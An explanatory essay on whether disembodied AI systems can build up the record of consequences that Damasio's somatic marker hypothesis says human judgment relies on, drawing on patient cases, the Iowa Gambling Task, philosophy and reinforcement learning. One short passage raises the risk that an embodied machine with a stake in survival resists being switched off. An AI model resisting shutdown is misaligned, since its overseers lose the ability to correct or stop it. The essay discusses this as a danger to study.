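# Whether an AI system without a body can build up the record of consequences that human judgment draws on

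## Somatic markers and the record of consequences

In the early 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis, the theory that people choose well partly because the outcomes of past choices left bodily feelings that return when a similar choice comes up. He based it on patients with damage to the front of the brain, who could still reason about a choice but could no longer make a good one. If good judgment draws on a history of felt outcomes, a language model may be unable to build up that history because it has no body to feel them with. Others reply that learned reward, the mass of human writing, or a simulated body could serve the same purpose.

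### Elliot

Damasio's central case is a man he calls Elliot. *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, a Psychiatric Times review of the book that made the case famous, describes him as an intelligent, successful professional in his thirties who lost parts of both frontal lobes to a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Neuropsychologists generally identify him as patient EVR from an earlier case report by Paul Eslinger and Damasio. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), whose review includes that report, EVR had behaved prudently and responsibly, in private and at work, until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

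Elliot then went into terrible business ventures against the warnings of friends and family, and two marriages ended in divorce, according to SuperSummary's study guide to Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994). In the book itself, Damasio writes that Elliot saw the disastrous results of his decisions and still did not learn from them.

Damasio searched at length for a loss of intelligence, the obvious explanation, but Elliot did well on the tests. His IQ was in the superior range, and he made no mistakes when asked to hold three consonants in mind while counting backwards. He had no trouble with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and many patients with frontal damage keep using the old one. He also gave sensible estimates for questions like "how many giraffes are there in New York City?", which take some reasoning from scattered facts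 because nobody has the answer memorized.

Perhaps, then, he had lost his knowledge of how people behave. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested this with a series of social problems. In one of them a bank teller hands over too much money, and the subject has to describe how the story might go on; the score depends on how often the subject considers what would follow from an action. Elliot did better than the control group. He was also good at working out how someone might make friends in a new neighbourhood, and at picking the likely outcome of a scene in a cartoon. So Elliot could describe what a bad choice would lead to. In his own life he made the bad choices anyway. (Nothing in Elliot's life depended on his answers to Saver, which may be part of why the answers were so good.)

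Elliot had lost the ability to feel emotion, a condition Damasio summed up as "to know but not to feel". He described his own ruin like an uninvolved spectator, and Damasio suffered more listening to the story than Elliot seemed to suffer telling it. Another colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and of people about to drown. After one of these sessions, Elliot said without being asked that subjects that used to move him no longer did.

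At this stage the evidence for a theory was a correlation. Flat emotion and bad decisions both appeared after one operation, and the damage included the core of the right frontal lobe, which was destroyed, as well as the vmPFC. Damasio writes that he saw the same pairing in many other patients over two decades. That makes coincidence unlikely, but lesions in this area might still impair two neighbouring functions at once. To argue that flat emotion causes bad decisions, he needed a mechanism.

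### How a marker forms and returns

Damasio (1996) describes the mechanism in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. In a hypothetical case, a woman lends her savings to a charming acquaintance who is starting a business, and the money disappears. The loss upsets her so that her heart races and her stomach tightens, and her brain registers these changes. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) then records a link between this class of situation (a charming acquaintance, a vague plan, a request for money) and the kind of bodily state that went with it.

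The link itself contains very little, because only the connection between the facts of the episode and the bodily state has to last. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts, and the bodily state needs no permanent storage because the brain can produce it again when needed.

A few years later, somebody else with charm and a vague plan asks her for a loan. The relevant facts come back to her as images of the answers she could give and what might happen in a month or a year. At nearly the same moment, the stored link activates brain structures involved in emotion, including the amygdala, which helps trigger bodily reactions. Something close to the old bodily state returns as she pictures handing over the money, and so it marks that option as bad. This is the somatic (bodily) marker, a bodily feeling, or the brain's stand-in for one, that became linked to an option through past outcomes and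 biases later choices.

She may notice the marker as a sinking feeling, which works as an alarm. If her past experiences had been better, the marker would have worked as an incentive instead. She may also not notice it. Damasio allows for covert markers, which bias a person's attention and inclinations through chemical messengers such as dopamine, so she might turn down the loan without quite knowing why.

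On this account, markers assist reasoning by ruling out some options early and favouring others, which leaves a list short enough for the person to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, so the person has to reason through every one, which takes a long time and may leave out past experience altogether. Damasio thinks this explains the slow and faulty decisions of many patients with vmPFC damage, and he regards random or impulsive choice as a related pattern.

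The bodily state can return by two routes. In the body loop, the brain changes the state of the heart, gut and muscles, and then senses the change. In the as-if body loop, the vmPFC signals directly to the regions that normally map the body, and those regions take on the pattern that a real bodily change would have produced, while the body itself stays the same. Damasio believes that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, and that people may now use the as-if loop more often.

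If a person can choose well with no change in the body at the time, then the lack of a racing heart at the moment of choice cannot disqualify an AI system. But the as-if loop still depends on a brain that has spent a lifetime mapping a real body, and it is much less clear what would count as an equivalent in a system that never had a body.

Damasio gives two reasons for involving the body. Personal and social situations often end in reward or punishment, and so in pleasure or pain, which the brain represents through the same system that maps the state of the body. He also conjectures that evolution first produced a mechanism for steering animals away from danger and towards advantage, and that people now use it for decisions about loans and friendships as well. He mentions that the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess had proposed that decisions need some kind of marker, without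 specifying what it consists of. A reader can therefore accept that choice needs markers but doubt that they must be bodily.

Damasio and his colleagues first tested the idea with pictures. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, while people looked at neutral scenes and at disturbing ones such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people responded to the disturbing pictures, and so did patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. Patients with vmPFC damage did not, although their skin conductance rose normally after a loud noise or a deep breath. Their bodies could still produce the response, but the meaning of a picture did not trigger it. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but the task involved no choice. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence note in a critical review that most of the evidence about choice comes from a single card game. Researchers still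 disagree about how far that evidence supports the hypothesis.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and colleagues (1994) devised the game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to detect in the laboratory a failing that had until then shown up only in patients' lives. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much money as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks that look the same. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the schedule of penalties or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

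| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | gain of $250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because each card pays twice as much as a card from the other decks, but they lose money over time. A player who only tried to avoid frequent penalties would still end up with a losing deck, because penalties are infrequent in B as well as D.

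Damasio reports results for 44 healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). The healthy players sampled all four decks and gradually settled on C and D by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. The difference between the groups was plain, but six patients is a small sample.

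The healthy players seem to have won by sensing which decks were risky rather than by arithmetic. The researchers asked some people with unusually good memories and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties as they played, and even they could not give the net gain or loss of each deck.

Two simpler explanations of the patients' losses are that they found the $100 payments irresistible or that they didn't mind the penalties. To check, the researchers reversed the game, so that every card carried an immediate penalty and the rewards came unpredictably. The patients behaved as before, which counts against both explanations. Damasio prefers the explanation that they could picture future outcomes perfectly well but had no markers to attach to them.

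A further study recorded skin conductance during play. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more in the four seconds or so before they drew from a bad deck, and this anticipatory skin conductance response grew as the game went on. Damasio takes it as a sign of a somatic marker. The patients never developed it. They responded normally when they lost money, but the response did not return before the next draw, which is probably the most telling detail in the experiments.

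Damasio also considers the possibility that healthy players work out early on which decks are bad and sweat because they know. He finds this less plausible, partly on evolutionary grounds and partly because players in his laboratory began to respond before they could report any idea of which decks were bad. Later experimenters have disputed that finding.

### Practical judgment

Damasio calls what such patients lose "practical reason", which is the ability to choose well in particular, uncertain situations where no rule settles what to do. The idea is much older than neurology. In book VI, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. His reason is that practical wisdom deals with particular cases as well as general truths, and people learn about particular cases through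 experience, which takes time. He adds that the young can repeat the right words about such matters without real conviction, whereas they do understand the mathematics they learn.

Elliot's case complicates this picture. He had decades of experience, remembered it well, and gave the right answers on Saver's tests. If Damasio is right, experience improves judgment only when past outcomes can still influence a new choice, and a person can lose that influence while keeping all the memories.

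The card game captures only part of this. It has a correct answer, which anyone could find by keeping a tally for each deck, while choosing a business partner does not. A good score therefore shows that past gains and losses are guiding the player's choices by some means, but it is weak evidence of how the same player would manage where a tally doesn't help.

### Four features of a consequence-record

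A somatic marker is one kind of consequence-record. A consequence-record is a stored link between a kind of situation or option and how it turned out, good or bad, and it affects later choices. The definition doesn't mention the body because requiring one would rule out AI systems without bodies by definition. The human record, as Damasio describes it, has four features, and a proposed substitute could easily have some and lack others.

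The record of consequences comes from the system's own acts. The woman in the example lent the money herself, and the links Damasio describes form through an individual's own experience. A friend who hears her story may also become more careful, but the friend has learned from a report.

A record of consequences also registers outcomes as good or bad for the system that keeps it. A weather station can store what followed every fall in air pressure for fifty years, but no storm in that series was bad for the station. Losing savings, by contrast, is bad for the person who loses them. Reward, the number used to score outcomes for a learning system, is a harder case. It ranks outcomes as better or worse, but people who agree about all the engineering can still disagree about whether it makes them better or worse for the system that receives it.

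In Damasio's scheme, the brain must permanently hold only the link between a kind of situation and the emotion that accompanied it before. Without that link, a woman who had been hurt by trusting one charming acquaintance would trust the next just as readily.

Finally, it biases later choices. Damasio's reading is that vmPFC patients fail at this step. They react to a loss when it happens, and they learn and retain facts normally, but they draw from deck A again. A store of past outcomes can be accurate and complete without affecting later choices.

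### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most of the argument about AI concerns language models, which are disembodied, meaning they have no body whose condition their actions can improve or harm. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of mostly human writing, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on its own attempts. The model answers a question or carries out a task, a human rating or an automatic check determines the reward, and the training program changes the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Some of these methods also train a value function, which estimates how much reward will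 follow from a situation or action.

A language model could hold a record of consequences in its weights or in the text it is currently reading. The weights last, but they normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model. If the model gives somebody ruinous advice about a loan, the outcome doesn't change the weights unless the developer later collects such cases and trains on them. During a conversation, the model can still take account of anything in the text, including a user's complaint that the last piece of advice went badly. It later loses access to that text unless another program stores it and brings it back, as some products do by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations.

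## The case that a living body is needed

A language model can store what followed from its past advice, in its weights or in saved notes. A critic who says that it can't build up a record of consequences must therefore mean something more than storage. The critic's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People choose well in particular, uncertain situations partly because a consequence-record guides them.
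2. A system can keep a record that works in this way only if it has a living body.
3. A language model has no living body.
4. So a language model cannot keep such a record.
5. Nothing else can do the record's work in practical judgment.
6. So a language model cannot have practical judgment of the kind people have.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, and step 3 is true of present models. Step 1 is a weak form of the somatic marker hypothesis that leaves out the body. Step 5 is easy to miss. Someone could accept everything before it and still think that a system might judge well in some other way. (A calculator adds correctly without having fingers to count on.)

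Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which can mean at least three things:

- The origin claim: the record must have begun in a body. Somebody's heart had to race when the savings disappeared.
- The content claim: the record must be about a body. When a similar choice comes up, what returns has to be a state of the heart, gut and muscles, or the brain's picture of one.
- The stakes claim: the outcomes must matter to the system that keeps the record, so that it can end up better or worse off.

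A fitness watch stores thousands of facts about a body, but none of them is good or bad for the watch. A bad contract can ruin a company even though a company has no body. A language model learns from text written by people who had physical reactions to what happened to them, so its record has a bodily origin in a sense, though not in a body of its own. Evidence for one of the three claims may therefore not support the other two.

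### Whose goals a machine pursues

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A program that plays Go wins because its engineers wanted it to win. A living thing has a goal that nobody assigned, which is to stay alive. It does this through homeostasis, which keeps the body's state within limits that allow life to continue. Man and Damasio describe feelings as how the mind registers the state of life in the body. A machine with a process resembling homeostasis might therefore gain its own motivation and a new way to evaluate what it does.

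Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposed robot made of soft materials full of sensors, so that it could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. Neural networks can already learn which lip movements go with which sounds. The robot's network would combine signals from different senses in a similar way, and would also combine what the robot sees with its internal condition. If the robot cut itself on broken glass, it could then learn to connect the sight of broken glass with damage, which would be very close to a somatic marker.

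This design shows the best reason for the content claim. If a learning system's reward falls from eight to three, the system learns only that the outcome was worse. A signal from torn skin also carries information about what is wrong and what to do about it. Human feelings carry the same kind of information. Fear, disgust and guilt are all unpleasant, but a frightened person wants to leave and a guilty one wants to apologize. However, this argument supports only the need for a richer signal than a single number, and a body is just one possible source.

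Man and Damasio support the origin claim with an evolutionary argument. Science News reports that they regard advanced thinking as an outgrowth of resources that first served homeostasis. That may well be true, but what a trait was first used for doesn't show what it depends on now. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly.

Man and Damasio also expect that a robot concerned with its own survival would discover its basic goals and values instead of receiving them from a designer. But engineers would have to build the robot to look after its own condition, so that goal would come from them. Man and Damasio could reply that animals didn't choose their drives either, since evolution supplied them. This is fair, but it means that an animal and a language model must differ in what happens to them when they fail, rather than in where their goals come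 from.

The article is a proposal supported by work on parts of such a robot, including electronic skin that can locate damage and materials that repair themselves. It reports no machine that feels or that makes better decisions because it can break. Under the proposal, a robot's body would be enough if it were vulnerable, even without living tissue, so step 2 of the argument is stricter than what Damasio defended in 2019.

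### Agents that can break

Damasio also co-wrote a more technical version of the idea, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines embodiment in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward by trial and error. It sets two conditions, both named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

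Christov-Moore and colleagues use the term "being-in-the-world" for the condition that an agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its means of acting, and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). A simulated agent might have to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, for example. They use "being-towards-death" for the condition that the agent has to keep working to avoid drifting towards terminal states, which no action can get it out of. Such an agent gets no restart, unlike programs that learn to play video games, which often "die" thousands of times and go on learning when the game restarts.

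Such an agent, they argue, will do best over the long run by keeping its empowerment high. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence which future states come about. In the simplest case, an agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of two bits. If an injury leaves it able to reach only two of those states, it has one bit. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same state, so its empowerment is zero.

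This puts the content claim in a form a programmer could use. An outcome is bad when it lowers the agent's chance of avoiding terminal states, and Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that changes in that predicted chance are the basis of good and bad feeling. If the prediction stays bad and the agent can't fix the problem, the result is stress, which signals that the agent should revise its policy or its model of the world.

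The account can also explain why a lost loan feels bad although it injures nobody. The woman who lent her savings to a charming acquaintance has fewer options next year. But a trading program with a fixed fund also has fewer options after a bad bet, and anyone can count those options without mentioning a body. Making the account general enough to cover more of practical judgment therefore weakens its connection to the body.

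Christov-Moore and colleagues partly accept this. They write that even ordinary simulated agents have a formal degree of embodiment, because their policies change with the rewards they receive, though they place living organisms at the far end of the scale. They also recommend doing the research in simulation, with sensors that lose precision as damage builds up and motors that weaken as energy runs low.

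They ran no new experiment and cite other groups' simulations as support. In some, agents that used their internal bodily state to choose between behaviours did better than standard designs, and their advantage grew in more complex environments. In others, agents had no reward for survival, only a drive to keep many courses of action open. They went straight to food when their energy was low and otherwise explored. So information about an internal condition helps an agent that has one to maintain. These results don't directly address whether a system without such a condition could learn to turn down a bad loan.

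The results on care fit the theory less well. Researchers put two agents in an environment where each had to regulate its internal state to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's deviation from a healthy state, and not when it could just observe the partner's condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that care appears when an agent extends its own boundaries to include others. But both agents were vulnerable from the start, and vulnerability alone didn't make either care about the other until the researchers changed the drive. An agent paired with a simulated pet also gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more, again when its representation included the pet's state.

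Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent with direct experience of irreversible change to become cautious about drastic decisions. But no agent can learn from its own death, so it has to learn from injuries and near misses. The researchers partly address this problem by treating death as the extreme of a scale that also includes smashing a glass jar (taking the lid off is easy to reverse). Many irreversible events lower on that scale have nothing to do with a body. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a database cannot get it back.

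A machine with something to lose may resist being switched off, and both articles acknowledge this danger. Man and Damasio answer that a robot with feelings should also have empathy, while Christov-Moore and colleagues think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be worse.

### What makes an outcome matter

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the stakes claim its classic form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He starts from metabolism, through which a living thing constantly replaces the matter that makes it up. It remains the same organism only as long as this continues. Jonas compares it with a torpedo that corrects its own course towards a ship. The torpedo exists even when it is switched off, but an organism has to keep going in order to exist, so Jonas thinks it has a concern in what happens to it. He concludes that an animal has a purpose of its own, while the torpedo only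 serves one.

A language model is like the torpedo in this comparison. When nobody is running it, its weights stay unchanged on a disk. Training alters them, but the model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing between rounds of training.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar position from modern biology. A cell produces its own proteins and membranes and maintains the conditions they need to assemble. Its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. An algorithm always acts on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, data and objective. Jaeger infers that no language model will ever set its own goals, and that true general intelligence is therefore extremely unlikely within the present framework of AI.

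The inference that systems without goals of their own will lack certain abilities looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Jaeger lists ambiguity among the things algorithms cannot deal with, and writes that a purely formal system has no room for double meanings. Current language models can explain puns, though. He could call this more mimicry, but if mimicry extends that far, knowing that a system has no goals of its own doesn't help us much in predicting what it will fail to do.

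Jonas also influenced enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats thinking as something a living creature does as it interacts with the world. Enactivists call a system precarious if it would fall apart without its own continual activity. Some of them apply the idea to language, which they regard as a way of acting that no collection of text could capture completely. People who talk to one another have bodies, take part in a shared activity, and have something at risk, such as a friendship or a reputation. The woman may offend a man she likes, for example, if she refuses the second loan. These enactivists say that language models lack all three, and think that present designs are probably incompatible with them in principle.

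All three arguments give a reasonable account of why outcomes matter to organisms. They don't yet show that outcomes must matter to a system before past ones can guide its choices, since the torpedo corrects its course even though the outcome doesn't matter to it.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland tried to show that caring makes a difference to performance. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), gives his conclusion as "computers don't give a damn". Haugeland argues that computers have no sense of self for events to diminish or enlarge, and that they will therefore misunderstand ordinary stories.

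Haugeland tells a story about a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. Very sheepishly, she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thinks that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the friend's embarrassment, and that appreciating it requires a self that can be embarrassed.

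Language models now routinely translate stories like this one and can explain why they are funny. Either the models have a sense of self, or a system without one can learn enough about embarrassment from human writing to pick the right word. The second is much easier to believe. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* makes two objections to an argument of this kind. Nobody has shown that a system must simulate the processes behind "ego involvement" to understand it, and even if it must, it could simulate such involvement without having any. The success of language models is consistent with both objections but doesn't show which is right.

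Another of Haugeland's examples deals more directly with consequences. In a fable of Aesop's, a farmer's son steps on a snake and dies of the bite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals until the farm is nearly ruined. The farmer brings the snake a gift and says that they are even and should be friends. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and the snake can never forget its tail. The farmer has treated the losses as amounts that cancel out. A system that maximizes total reward does the same by design, since a large enough gain makes up for any loss, but someone who has suffered a loss may find that no gain makes up for it. That difference could affect choices as well as feelings, though an engineer could also give a system limits that no gain can override.

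Haugeland later put more weight on responsibility. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he says that someone who didn't care about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, because the effort to resolve those conflicts moves research forward. He also thinks that people can refuse to follow a rule when they see that they ought to do something else, but that a machine cannot refuse to follow its highest-priority program.

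This argument is stronger than the one about translation because it explains how caring could improve judgment. An adviser who has ruined a client and feels responsible may keep thinking about the mistake for months without being asked. An engineer can also make a system review its failures, but someone first has to specify what counts as a failure. That is easy in chess, but no rule settles what to do in practical judgment. People often discover only afterwards that something went wrong, and they discover it because they care about what happened. If the stakes claim is right about performance, a system without stakes should do worst where nobody has specified what a bad outcome would be.

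*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies the argument to large language models and draws a stronger conclusion. It concludes that understanding requires care and the capacity for responsibility, so a system could not understand first and have them added later. On this view, even a perfect translation of the rat story would be no evidence that the model understood it. No test of performance could refute this position, so it cannot support a prediction that a language model will give worse advice.

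### Feeling and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He leaves room for future AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth's view with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is itself computational. If they are right, the distinction between life and computation may not separate organisms from machines in the way Seth's argument requires.

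If Seth is right that no language model feels anything, then a model has no felt outcomes, and perhaps nothing matters to it. It might still be able to keep a working record of consequences, because Damasio allows for covert markers, which people don't notice. Seth's argument counts against such a record only if the record has to be conscious.

### Whether a language model is like Elliot

Patients with vmPFC damage seem to offer a more direct argument. Elliot could describe what a bad decision would lead to and then made it anyway. A language model can also describe what happens to people who lend their savings to charming strangers, and it feels nothing. One might conclude that the model has Elliot's condition, and for the same reason.

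But Elliot and the patients who played the Iowa Gambling Task had bodies that still reacted to losses. If Damasio is right, those reactions no longer influenced their next choices. These patients show that a person with a living body can still choose badly when the link between knowledge and valuation is missing.

To show that the body is necessary, a researcher would need the opposite case, in which the link is in place but the body is missing. People with nerve damage that cuts off much of the feeling from their bodies come closer to this than Elliot does. An AI system with a learned estimate of how good or bad each option is would come closer still. The two sides disagree about whether such an estimate can guide practical judgment, and evidence from the patients cannot settle that question.

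Defenders of the body can reasonably reply that the link the damage broke had got its content from a body, because Elliot's brain had spent decades connecting situations with bodily states before the operation. The link is useful only if the brain can produce the bodily state it refers to. A language model might have the link but no bodily state for it to refer to, which would make it worse off than Elliot, who still had the bodily reactions.

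This answer shows that the human link refers to bodily states, but not that every such link must refer to them. When the woman considers the second loan, the returning state has to mark one option as bad strongly enough to affect what she does. The as-if body loop can do this without any change in the body. A learned estimate of value might do it too, though perhaps with less detail about what is wrong and how to fix it.

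To test the comparison, researchers could check whether a language model answers questions about consequences correctly but fails to use those answers when it has to act, as Elliot did. If the model does use them, it doesn't resemble Elliot in the way that made his case interesting.

### Swampman

The defenders' answer about the vmPFC patients relies on history, since the link's content came from a body in the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a thought experiment that tests how much that history matters. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to carry on writing his articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

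Now suppose the lightning had copied the woman who lost her savings. The copy's brain is physically identical, so it contains the same link. When a charming man with a vague plan asks the copy for a loan, her stomach tightens and she says no. She chooses as well as the original would have, though she has never lent anybody anything.

Strictly speaking, the copy has no consequence-record of her own, because none of those outcomes happened to her, but she has something that works in exactly the same way. The history therefore seems to matter for whose record it is, while the present state of the brain determines what the record does. If she said "I learned that the hard way", she would be wrong, but she would still protect her money. The origin claim therefore looks false as a claim about how the record works.

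Davidson would not accept that the copied woman had chosen well. He held that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that the sounds it makes have no meaning, because it never learned them in the situations that give words their meaning. On this view Swampman has no thoughts at all, at least at first, so the copied woman's unease isn't about untrustworthy men or anything else. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Even if it is true, it affects only what her state means, and she would still behave the same way.

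A more practical reply is that real brains don't form by lightning. The copy's links fit the world only through a very unlikely coincidence, and any real system needs some process that makes its record fit. For people, that process is a life in which their choices turned out well or badly. This is a fair point about where reliable records come from, but it requires only that a history of outcomes somehow shaped the system. It leaves open whether those outcomes had to happen in a body, or to the system that now uses the record.

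Copies of a language model raise the same question in practice. When a developer loads the weights onto a new server, the new copy has never itself been trained, yet nobody expects it to give worse advice than the original. Davidson's doubts about whether a chance duplicate's words have meaning may not apply, because the developer copied the weights on purpose. But the copy has no past of its own in which it made the mistakes that training corrected.

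The Swampman thought experiment does not count against the content claim or the stakes claim, because Swampman has a living body from his first moment. His bodily states return in the normal way, he will soon be hungry, and a bad loan would hurt him as much as it would hurt anyone else. A defender of the stakes claim can accept everything the thought experiment shows about history and still hold that a language model lacks the stakes that Swampman has.

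## The case that a learned reward history can do the same work

People who build learning systems answer the argument from the body by treating a somatic marker as a learned valuation, an estimate of how well an option will turn out based on how similar options turned out before. A person may feel this estimate as a tight stomach, while a machine can represent it as a number. If the number guides later choices as well as the feeling does, a system can keep a consequence-record without a living body, and step 2 of the critic's argument is false. A critic who reserves the word "record" for living things would still have to defend step 5, because the number might serve the same function.

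The idea is older than language models. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers that combine emotion with learning from reward. It describes the somatic marker as feedback about how desirable a current or imagined situation is, which is close to the definition of a value function. It also mentions recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC, where some neurons respond mainly when an expected reward fails to arrive. So the part of the brain that Elliot's surgeons damaged may carry out some of the brain's reward learning.

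### The gambling decks as a learning problem

To play the Iowa Gambling Task, a reinforcement learner needs one number for each deck. This number, V, is its current estimate of what a card from that deck is worth. After each draw, the learner compares V with the reward r, which here is the card's payment minus any penalty. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error, and it is positive when the card was better than expected. The learner then moves V part of the way towards r:

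V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, sets how far V moves. Suppose α is 0.1, every V starts at 0, and the large penalty in decks B and D falls on the tenth card. The first card from deck B pays $100, so the prediction error is 100 and V rises to 10. The second card gives an error of 90, and V rises to 19. After nine cards, V for deck B is about 61. Nine cards from deck D, at $50 each, bring its V to about 31. The learner now rates deck B, the losing deck, twice as highly as deck D, the winning one.

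The tenth card from deck B pays $100 and costs $1,250, so r is −1,150. The prediction error is about −1,211, and adding a tenth of it to V lowers V from 61 to about −60. The tenth card from deck D gives an r of −200, and that deck's V falls only to about 8. The learner now prefers D without having kept a tally of either deck, and the healthy players seem to have come to prefer it the same way.

| Cards drawn from each deck | V for deck B | V for deck D |
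|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61 | 31 |
| 10 | −60 | 8 |
| 19 | 38 | 34 |
| 20 | −81 | 10 |

The table also shows that a value estimate can lead to bad choices if the learner forgets too quickly. Recent cards count for more than old ones, so the effect of a loss fades. If the learner keeps drawing equally from both decks, nine more wins bring deck B back above deck D just before the next big loss. A learner that mostly picks the deck with the highest V would avoid this, because it would leave deck B alone and B's V would stay at −60. Another solution is to replace 0.1 with 1/n, where n is the number of cards drawn from that deck so far. V is then a plain average, which after ten cards is −25 for B and +25 for D, but it adjusts slowly if the decks change.

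Most decisions take longer than a card to pay off. For these, a common method called temporal difference learning compares each estimate with the one that follows it:

prediction error = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the example of the woman who lent her savings, bad experiences might have lowered the value of "he has my money" to −60, while the value of "he is asking for a loan" is still 0. If γ is 1, handing over the money immediately produces an error of −60, although nothing has gone wrong yet this time. The learner therefore lowers its estimate for the loan request too. With repetition, the bad estimate moves back from the loss to the decision that led to it.

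The healthy players' skin conductance response also came before the draw. This fits the idea that a marker is a learned valuation, though any successful way of learning about danger would give some warning.

### What the deck learner has and what it lacks

The deck learner has three of the four features of the human record. Its estimates come from cards it drew itself, they stay in memory as V after the card is gone, and they bias later choices as long as the rule for picking a deck uses them. The fourth feature is that outcomes register as good or bad for the system that keeps the record. The learner ranks −1,150 below 100, but that ranking doesn't show whether the loss is bad *for the learner*, which is the same question as in the dispute about stakes.

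A human marker also applies to a kind of situation, whereas a list of estimates for four decks has none for a fifth. Larger systems use a neural network as the value function, which takes a description of a situation and tends to give similar situations similar estimates. A loss to one charming acquaintance can then lower the estimate for dealing with the next.

The same terms help describe the patients with vmPFC damage, who reacted to a loss and then went back to the deck that had caused it. A learner would do this if α were zero, since it would register a large error every time and never change V. It would also do this if V fell to −60 but the rule for picking a deck ignored V. The patients' choices alone can't show which of these went wrong.

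### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to value functions in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked what in human life corresponds to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and suggested childhood and evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity to both. However, he said that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training, and knows much less but knows it more deeply.

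Sutskever thought evolution might have an advantage over pre-training here, and gave the example of a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the description resembles Damasio's patients.

Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, and asked whether pre-training might supply one implicitly. Sutskever said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious". He said the machine-learning counterpart of emotions "should be some kind of a value function thing". He added that there was no great analogy, because value functions didn't play a very prominent part in what people were doing at the time.

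Sutskever explained what was missing by describing how developers trained reasoning models. The model takes thousands of steps, or hundreds of thousands, to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training program applies that score to every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. A value function can estimate sooner whether an approach is working. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the move was bad. Similarly, a system that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach could learn at that point not to try the same approach next time. Patel mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek's argument that there are too many possible paths for a model to learn such estimates. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

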